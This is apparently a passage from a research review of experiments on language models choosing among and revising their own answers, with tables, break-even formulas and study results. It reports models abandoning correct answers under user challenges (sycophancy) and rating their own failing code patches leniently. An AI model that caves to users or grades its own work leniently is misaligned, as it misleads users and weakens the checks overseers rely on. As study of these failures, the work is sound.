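### No reliable advantage, or a large one

Two experiments in which models choose among their own answers appear to contradict each other. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, gave 14 models lists of their own answers and asked each model to pick the best. In their example, a model is asked which US state was last to reintroduce alcohol after prohibition, and its four answers are "Utah", "Utah (State)", "State of Utah" and "Miami". They compared the chosen answer's score with the score of an answer drawn at random from the same list.

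The tasks were school arithmetic, trivia, questions that test truthfulness, and instruction following. The models chose significantly better than chance in only two of more than fifty comparisons, both on trivia, where Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. Averaged over the models, the difference was close to zero or slightly negative on every task.

Although Jiang and colleagues did not find a reliable advantage, their results suggest a small one for the better models. The four models they single out as strongest (the two large Llama-3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo) chose better than chance in 14 of their 15 comparisons, mostly by a point or two on the three tasks scored in percentages. If every comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about once in 2,000 attempts. The evidence is weaker than those odds imply, because the four models were singled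 out after the results were known.

The models may also have had little room to improve by choosing among their answers. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, so many lists probably repeated one answer several times. Choosing can't change the score when the answers on a list are all right or all wrong. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the arithmetic problems right, so perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

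Some models chose worse than chance. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. Part of the drop may have occurred because replies that named none of the options received the score of the worst answer on the list, though such replies were usually rare.

Jiang and colleagues found that adding more solved examples to the prompt, or examples with written reasoning, did not reliably help models choose among their answers. Models did choose better when the wrong options were made easier to rule out. On trivia, the researchers replaced a model's wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and on arithmetic they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The improvement was large on trivia, which suggests that the models had chosen poorly because their own wrong answers were plausible. Two Google models trained partly to fill gaps in text, rather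 than only to predict the next token, also gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthfulness, but their training data differed too, so the cause is uncertain.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, spent far more computing on the choice. Their procedure with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had three steps:

1. The model writes 200 answers to a question, at a high temperature that makes them varied.
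2. It checks each answer up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the answer as a formal proof, looks for errors and gives a verdict. The answer's score is the share of checks that approve it.
3. The answer with the highest score wins. If the top three are within five percentage points of one another and disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, by finding where they diverge and deciding which side is right.

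The table shows how many questions the model got right. The last two columns give the share of headroom recovered, calculated from these counts.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Single answer | Vote among 200 | Self-selection among 200 | Any of 200 correct | Recovered by vote | Recovered by self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30% | 70% |
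| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 49% | 59% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 23% | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 16% | 46% |

Self-selection beat the vote on all four. On one AIME problem, for example, only one of the 200 answers was correct, giving 601, while 124 gave 1, so the vote chose 1. When the model checked the solutions, it approved the correct one 98% of the time and those that gave 1 only 36% of the time. It also approved solutions that gave 6 in 76% of checks, so a single check could easily have led it to a wrong answer.

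The results come from single runs, and a lead of four questions out of 15 is weak evidence. The leads of 17 and 22 questions on the two LiveBench sets are less likely to be luck. On the olympiad questions within LiveBench Math, the method did slightly worse than the vote, with 10 correct answers to the vote's 11.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Zhao and colleagues used many more samples and made them more varied, which gave a rare correct answer a better chance of appearing. They also checked each answer repeatedly. Suppose a judge approves a correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. With one check of each, and a coin toss to settle ties, it picks the correct answer 55% of the time. With 50 independent checks of each, it picks the correct answer about 84% of the time. Repetition helps only if the judge approves the correct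 answer more often than the wrong one. If it approves a particular wrong answer more often, extra checks make it more likely to pick that answer.

How the model checked its answers also mattered. On MATH, self-selection without the final pairwise comparisons got 457 questions right, fewer than the 460 from voting. Adding the comparisons raised this to 467. In a smaller test on 120 AIME solutions, the model accepted 93% of correct solutions and rejected 93% of wrong ones with the rewriting step, compared with 89% and 88% without it.

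Other models did badly when asked for a verdict without such help. Zhao and colleagues gave several commercial models pairs of correct and incorrect answers from their experiments. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct answers but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of about 54%. When it saw both answers together, it identified the correct one 43.2% of the time, which is below chance. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 84.5%. The researchers chose harder cases, so the figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary answers. But the results are consistent with those of Jiang and colleagues, since most of the models in both experiments had to judge without a developed checking procedure.

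The two set-ups also differed in their range of models and tasks, and no experiment changed one factor at a time between them. Zhao and colleagues did vary the numbers of samples and checks for Gemini, and found the largest gains when they increased both. On questions where at least one sample was correct but the vote got the answer wrong, accuracy rose with more samples, even though there were also more wrong answers to choose from. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct answer that is also well argued, and so easier to approve.

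Self-selection uses far more computing than the vote among 200 answers it is compared with, because each answer can be checked 50 times. But the extra computing would have done little to improve voting. A vote among 1,000 answers was no better overall than one among 200, and on the AIME a vote among 10,000 was no better than one among 50.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost of the full procedure at about $650 per AIME question, or $200 if the model drops unpromising answers after ten checks. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks cut the cost to $12 but lowered accuracy somewhat. When Flash checked Pro's answers, the method got 456 of the MATH questions right, slightly fewer than a vote among Pro's answers did.

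### When further attempts do harm

A system can keep sampling until a judge accepts an answer, instead of comparing a fixed set of answers. More attempts can't raise the system's accuracy above that of the accepted answers, as the formula for repeated tries in the opening section shows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much this limit matters for short programs. They used each benchmark's original tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs worked.

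Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. People wrote the tests used to check answers in this experiment. If a model checked its own answers instead, accuracy would be limited in the same way whenever it sometimes accepted wrong ones. It could also reject correct answers, which Stroebl and colleagues assume the tests did not do.

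More attempts can also make the accepted programs less reliable. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy tasks, 90% of attempts are correct and the tests reject the rest. On the hard tasks, 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass. After one attempt per task, about 2% of accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, a third are wrong, because the system keeps trying each hard task until a program passes.

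If an accepted wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best in this example, and unlimited attempts are worse than none. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the best number of attempts at that ratio was similarly low, at five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. At higher ratios it could be zero. For some models the reliability of accepted programs fell much more slowly, and the best number of attempts was much larger when errors did little harm.

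This is consistent with the gains from 200 samples. Zhao and colleagues' procedure compares all the scores before choosing, so it can pick an answer with 98% approval over one with 76%. A system that stops at the first acceptable answer never reaches the better one. Comparing scores still fails when a wrong answer scores highest, and a system that must always submit an answer will submit wrong ones to the questions it can't solve.

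### Newer models and harder questions

In one experiment in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), two models each chose among their own answers by comparing them in pairs. Both models did best with this method, which beat approving or rejecting each answer separately. Its advantage was clearest on harder or more varied tasks, including the HMMT mathematics competition, the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and choosing good chess moves. On the AIME, where accuracy was already high, voting remained competitive.

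By contrast, the reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from accepting or rejecting their own solutions. Pairwise comparison may partly explain these different results, since a judge can look for an error where two solutions conflict, but the models and tasks also differed. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, 2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning got little benefit from self-verification on visual mathematics problems.

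No method of choosing can help when every sample is wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) therefore has the model use what it found while checking its answers to write new ones, and then choose again. On programming problems where all five original attempts had failed, this produced a correct program in 15.38% of cases with a Gemma model and 3.26% with a Qwen model. The models might have solved some of these problems with a few more independent attempts, so these rates alone don't show how much the checking contributed. Across two models and eight benchmarks, the method did better than choosing from the original answers in nine of 16 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three.

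## Experiments in which a model revises its own answer

Instead of choosing among several answers, a model can look over a single answer and rewrite it. The usual method is a prompt in three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt tells it to review its answer and find any problems.
3. A third prompt tells it to answer again in light of those problems.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answer to a problem in which Christina invites 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered $18. On review, it corrected the mistake and answered $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems, it wrongly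 reported a mistake in the calculation and dropped the correct answer.

Early papers emphasised the successes. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its output over several rounds, and Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which a model writes reflections on a failed attempt before trying again. Kim and colleagues reported that self-correction with their method, RCI, raised accuracy by about 7% on school arithmetic and 15% on common-sense questions.

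### With and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues investigated the source of these gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They used the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the multiple-choice questions in CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts from memory. In one version of the experiment, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. Both versions allowed up to two rounds of revision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

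| Model and test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

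When the answer key determines which answers get revised, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. Accuracy can also rise through guessing alone. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing at random among the untried options would correct, on average, half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. Guessing would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, higher than it reached by revising its answers.

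Without the answer key, accuracy was lower after two rounds in every row. The same was true of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B on the two tests they were given. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, since the researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions from each of the larger sets. In arithmetic, GPT-4 answered 13 fewer questions correctly and GPT-4-Turbo three fewer.

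The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy the models lost. With the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo finished with only one fewer correct arithmetic answer than it started with. Llama-2 fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt. None of the three prompts tried on these two models raised either model's accuracy on either test.

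GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the arithmetic problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They suggest that accuracy fell more on common-sense questions because the wrong options are often somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

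### Why earlier studies had found gains

The gains reported for RCI and for Reflexion on HotpotQA came from using the answer key. Someone who has the key doesn't need the model's answer, so these results don't show what a user could achieve without it. Huang, Chen and colleagues found two other flaws in the earlier evidence.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. This uses more computing than answering once, so comparing debate with a single answer can overstate its value. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested debate on arithmetic with three copies of GPT-3.5. Two rounds of debate produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, and a vote over only three scored 82.5%. The paper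 argues that debate works mainly as another way of finding the most common answer, and that the models' criticism of one another contributes little.

The other flaw was a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts and was scored on the share it included. In the first prompt, it wasn't clearly told to use them all, but in the review prompt it was asked which were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 at the start to include all the concepts, its first attempts covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

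### How accurate a reviser has to be

Even a model that repairs a large share of its errors can lose accuracy by revising, if most of its answers were right to begin with. Suppose a share p of first answers is correct. Revision spoils a share a of the correct answers and repairs a share b of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This exceeds p if the repairs, (1 − p)b, outnumber the spoiled answers, pa. Dividing both sides by a(1 − p) gives the break-even condition

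b/a > p/(1 − p)

| Accuracy before revision | The repair rate must exceed the spoilage rate by a factor of | Spoilage rate above which even perfect repair loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | never |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of the arithmetic problems correctly. If revision made more than 4.7% of those answers wrong, its accuracy could not rise, even if it corrected every error. Its accuracy fell to 89.0%, so revision made at least 6.8% of the initially correct answers wrong.

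By contrast, a filter helps on a question if and only if TPR + TNR exceeds 1. The two conditions are equivalent if the model replaces each answer it rejects with a fresh, independent attempt. A fresh attempt is right with probability p, so the model changes a share a = (1 − TPR)(1 − p) of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share b = TNR·p of its wrong answers. Substituting these into the break-even condition and cancelling gives TPR + TNR > 1.

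If revision lowers accuracy, either the model rejects right answers to a question at least as readily as wrong ones, or its rewritten answers are worse than fresh attempts would be. The second explanation is plausible for the three-step prompt, because a model that has just written a mistaken criticism has to answer with that criticism in its context, while a fresh attempt would often return to the right answer. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its errors.

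### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error detection and correction separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order. For the first four tasks, people marked the first mistake in each chain and agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket problems.

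In one example, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" into alphabetical order. The fourth step in its chain of reasoning leaves out "hypochlorite", but the word returns in the final answer, which is correct. A model asked to check a chain like this has to name the step with the mistake, here step four, or say that there are no mistakes.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five models tested, at 52.9% when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 stayed below 25%. Asking for written reasoning about each step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 65% to 91% on shuffled objects but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Methods that required more output also led to more false alarms on sound reasoning chains, perhaps because each extra step gave the model another chance to report a mistake.

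The models weren't much better at noticing that an answer contained a mistake than at naming the exact step where it occurred, although noticing is the easier task. When GPT-4 judged answers step by step, it scored between 76 and 86 on a measure where calling every answer wrong would score 78.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair an answer, the researchers told it where its first mistake was. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model resample the faulty step up to eight times until it changed, and let it finish from there. For comparison, they did the same at randomly chosen locations. The last column below follows from the break-even condition, which revision meets when first-answer accuracy is below b/(a + b).

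| Task | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Revision pays if first-answer accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 12% | 24% | 11% | 68% |
| Shuffled objects | 20% | 44% | 7% | 87% |
| Logical deduction | 22% | 37% | 11% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 11% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Nested brackets | 5% | 18% | 7% | 73% |

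Knowing the location of the mistake roughly doubled the number of wrong answers the model corrected on most tasks, which supports Tyen and colleagues' view that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct mistakes, however, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The model could also change right answers to wrong ones, because some chains of reasoning reach the right answer despite a mistake. On the shuffled objects task, the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The rates at which right answers became wrong are rough estimates, since four of the five tasks had only 45 right answers each. In arithmetic, no right answers became wrong, but the true rate could still be several percent.

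### Answers abandoned under doubt

A model may change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", even though the question gives it no information about the problem. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with what they call the FlipFlop experiment, running 67,640 conversations in which a simulated user challenged a model's answer to a question with a fixed set of options. The ten models changed their answers 46% of the time. Accuracy fell for all ten, by an average of 17 percentage points, with losses ranging from about 1 point for Cohere's Command-XL to 35 for Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

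Requests for confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23, about as much as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. When the original answer is right, these stronger challenges are misleading external feedback, so the larger losses partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The losses from the milder challenges are closer to a failure of intrinsic self-correction, though a model may also take "Are you sure?" as a hint that it is wrong.

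All ten models were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it would have had to correct wrong answers at 7.6 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. Its ratio was at most 2.9, which assumes that it replaced every wrong answer it abandoned with a right one. With the seven tasks pooled, abandoning right answers lowered its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, and revising wrong ones could have raised it by at most 3.5. The measured loss was 6.4 points.

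Although GPT-4 was bad at revising its answers, its reactions to them could have served as a slightly useful filter. About 90.7% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 88.4% of all its first answers. This calculation pools different questions, so some of the difference may arise because the answers it didn't keep were to harder questions.

### Conditions under which revision works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research published up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model could give using the same resources it has for revision. A test is therefore unfair if the system searches the web only while revising, because it could have searched before answering. It is fair to let the system run a program only during revision to find bugs, because the program must be written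 first.

By this standard, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback that it had produced in response to a prompt. They found three situations in which self-correction did work:

- The task is unusually easy to check. A list of politicians born in New York, for example, breaks up into separate questions about each person.
- Reliable external feedback is available, such as the result of running a program.
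- Developers have trained the model on a large number of corrections, which a later section covers.

Kamoi and colleagues also count the Game of 24 as easy to check. But in Stechly and colleagues' experiments, criticising its own solutions to the game helped GPT-4 only when it wrote out the arithmetic.

Revision can also improve answers without the model recognising what was wrong with them. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave small models questions that invite a stereotyped guess but don't contain enough information for an answer, so the unbiased reply is always "unknown". On questions about age, prompts telling Mistral-7B to avoid stereotypes raised its share of unbiased replies from 58.6% to 87.0%, and adding a chain of thought raised it to 99.3%. A model can follow such a prompt by answering "unknown" more often,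 whether or not it has noticed any bias. Part of the gain may also come from the first-prompt flaw described above, because the prompt describes a good answer.

In a second test, the models continued passages of text, and revision often made the continuations less toxic. The researchers then showed a model two of its own versions and asked which was less toxic. Mistral-7B identified the less toxic version less often than it had reduced toxicity by revising. When neither method used a chain of thought, feedback from a larger model worked better than unaided revision on all twelve of the researchers' tests. Feedback cut the average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.022, while unaided revision cut it to 0.043.

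When external feedback identifies an error, the model still has to act on that feedback. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model uses a tool to check the web links in its answers and replaces any that don't work. In the final answers, 0.6% of links were dead with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compared with 7.5% with the smaller GPT-5-nano. With GPT-5-nano, 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

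### Reviews within a chain of thought

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it before they reply, without a second prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition and olympiad problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another language model marked every line of the chain of thought that stated a possible final answer. People checked a sample of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers counted the text between one stated answer and the next as a review.

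More than 90% of the reviews left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct statement of it with another. For most models, fewer than 2% of reviews replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first stated answer made up 17% to 48% of the total text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reviewed their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where more answers need correcting.

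The 2% figure understates how useful the reviews were, because most first answers were already right and a model that reviews one answer five times can correct it only once. The share of initial errors that disappear is a better measure. When the researchers stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reviewing therefore reduced the number of errors by about a fifth, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the program that detected the first answer, which could stop the model too early.

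In all eight models, the reviews met the break-even condition that GPT-4's revisions had failed in 2023. Qwen3-8B started at about 81% accuracy, so meeting the condition means it corrected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. These models had training that earlier ones lacked, and no prompt told them to look for problems in a finished answer. The study doesn't show which difference mattered more. It also doesn't count checking done before a model first states an answer, so it may underestimate how much these models correct themselves.

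### Revising olympiad proofs

The strongest evidence against a general inability to self-correct comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang ran their procedure separately with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools:

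1. The model writes a proof, under instructions to prefer an honest partial result to a guess.
2. It reviews and improves the proof.
3. Under a separate prompt, it acts as a strict grader and lists the problems, distinguishing critical errors from gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to fix them.
4. It may then review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the proof and returns to the third step.

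The system accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times. If critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, the system ends the run, and the researchers can start a new one.

With each of the three models, the procedure solved five of the six problems. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, the same models had each written 32 solutions per problem and selected one. They scored 31.6% (Gemini), 21.4% (Grok) and 38.1% (GPT-5). MathArena also ran the procedure with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

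The break-even condition helps explain why revision could help so much here. Huang and Yang describe the quality of the first drafts they inspected as "pretty low". If 30% of proofs are right, revision raises accuracy as long as the repair rate is more than 0.43 times the spoilage rate. For GPT-4 in arithmetic, it had to be more than 21 times the spoilage rate. Requiring a proof to pass five times in a row also makes grading stricter. If each reading is independent and misses the flaw in a wrong proof half the time, the proof is accepted only 3% of the time. A right proof that passes each reading with 90% probability is accepted 59% of the time. In practice, a model may miss the same flaw at every reading. Huang and Yang report that their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

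The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so the second step helped partly by giving it more tokens. The 32-sample comparison also gave the models extra computing, but not necessarily as much as the revision procedure did. A controlled test would use equal computing for new proofs, revisions without criticism, and revisions with it. Still, the models produced correct proofs far more often with the revision procedure, and no outside source told them what was wrong.

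### What still holds of "cannot self-correct"

The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without external feedback no longer holds in general. The evidence against it includes the olympiad results, the smaller gains from reviews within a chain of thought, and Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld experiment, in which a prompt taught the model how to check a plan. A narrower claim about the three-step prompt still holds. Telling a model to look for problems gives it no information about whether there are any, and can easily do more harm than good on questions that the model mostly answers correctly.

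It is less clear how the original experiment would turn out on the frontier models of late 2026. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) lists larger samples and tests on GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as future work, so it doesn't answer this question. According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models. Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors. Their lower correction rate need not mean that they are worse at correcting any particular error, because they avoid making many of the easy ones.

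If that pattern is general, models gain less easily from revision as they improve. For revision to raise accuracy, a model that is right 60% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, it must do so at more than 19 times that rate, and the remaining errors are harder to correct. A strong model can then gain only if it almost never spoils a right answer. This may be why the reasoning models in Kang and colleagues' study gained, since they rarely changed an answer once they had reached it.

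## Experiments on whether a model overlooks errors because they are its own

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then, when asked to check, confirms its answer. There are three possible explanations:

- **Missing knowledge.** The model has no idea what the capital is, so it guessed, and it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.
- **A repeated misconception.** The model firmly associates the capital with Sydney, and the association that produced the answer also leads the model to approve it.
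- **Leniency.** The model would have rejected Sydney in somebody else's answer but lets it stand in its own.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by presenting the model's own error to it as someone else's work, and by showing it other models' errors on the same questions.

| Explanation | Same error, shown as someone else's | Other models' errors on the same questions | What should help |
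|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Misses it | Misses them too | A checker that knows more, or external feedback |
| Repeated misconception | Misses it | Catches more of them | A checker without the misconception |
| Leniency | Catches it | Catches them | The same model in a fresh conversation |

Leniency here means failing to notice an error. A model's preference for its own text when comparing the quality of two answers is a separate matter, which the next section covers.

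### Mistakes that follow from a hasty answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and then justified their answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, when the product is 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

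ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. When the researchers asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims in its justifications, ChatGPT recognised 67.4% as false and GPT-4 87.0%. Most of these claims therefore came from the models committing to an answer before working it out and then writing something consistent with it, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Asking them to think step by step removed all the errors on senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. These rates are now out of date because reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

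The recognition rates may also overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because they count only false claims. On the prime numbers, a model that answered "no" to everything would get every original question wrong and then recognise every false factor. This matters less on the other two tasks, where the original mistake was a "yes". The experiment shows that one mistake can lead a model to make others, but not that it judges its own mistakes leniently, because nobody asked the models to check their work in the original conversation.

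### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own reply and in the user's message. In one condition, the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the model continues a reply that already begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without correcting the error in the first condition but corrects it in the second.

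The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school arithmetic solutions with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions to harder problems in which another model had made a real mistake. For each model, Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's turn) / (accuracy when it is in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 28.4% has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was also 64.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

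Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as "Are you sure?" did in the FlipFlop experiment.

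Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical reply in four widely used collections of example conversations contained no words that might signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical reply in two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the latter collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Existing reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

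This explanation suggests that the models often don't start checking, rather than that they check too leniently. A model is expected to respond when a user sends a wrong answer, but it can simply stop after finishing a sentence in its own reply. Tsui also notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of the error's speaker and its position, because both differ between the two conditions.

### Asking for a verdict and changing only the presentation

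*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing leniency because it always asks for a judgement. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated the patches' correctness on a ten-point scale, and the software's own tests determined which patches worked. A model rated a patch in the same message in which it wrote the patch, in a follow-up message, or in a fresh conversation where the user's message contained the patch.

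In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating was requested in a follow-up and 89% when it was in the same message as the patch. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a stricter threshold couldn't fully correct for the leniency. The ratings still separated working patches from failing ones fairly well, so a developer could use them to filter patches, though less reliably than ratings from a fresh conversation.

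Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference. When the patch stayed in the user's message, ratings of its security risk typically differed by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt credited the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Presenting the patch as the model's own earlier message had a much larger effect, but mainly when the model had actually written it. Claude Sonnet 4 still separated working GPT-5 patches from failing ones 99% of the time when they were presented this way.

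That last result seems to conflict with Tsui's, since most of the models Tsui tested overlooked errors they hadn't written. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, while Tsui waited to see whether the model would correct itself unprompted. If so, much of the blind spot Tsui found comes from models not checking, and asking for a verdict would remove that part. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured is smaller but harder to remove. In a test of security ratings, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

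A simpler task shows a similar effect on a model's confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then answer again, sometimes with advice supposedly from another model. In half the conditions, they hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1% when it could. Without any advice, its confidence in its first choice was almost perfectly calibrated when that choice was hidden and about 21 points too high when it was visible.

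When the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is consistent with the small effect of stated authorship in the patch experiment, because saying "another model wrote this" may be enough to remove leniency even if saying "you wrote this" about text in the user's message isn't enough to create it.

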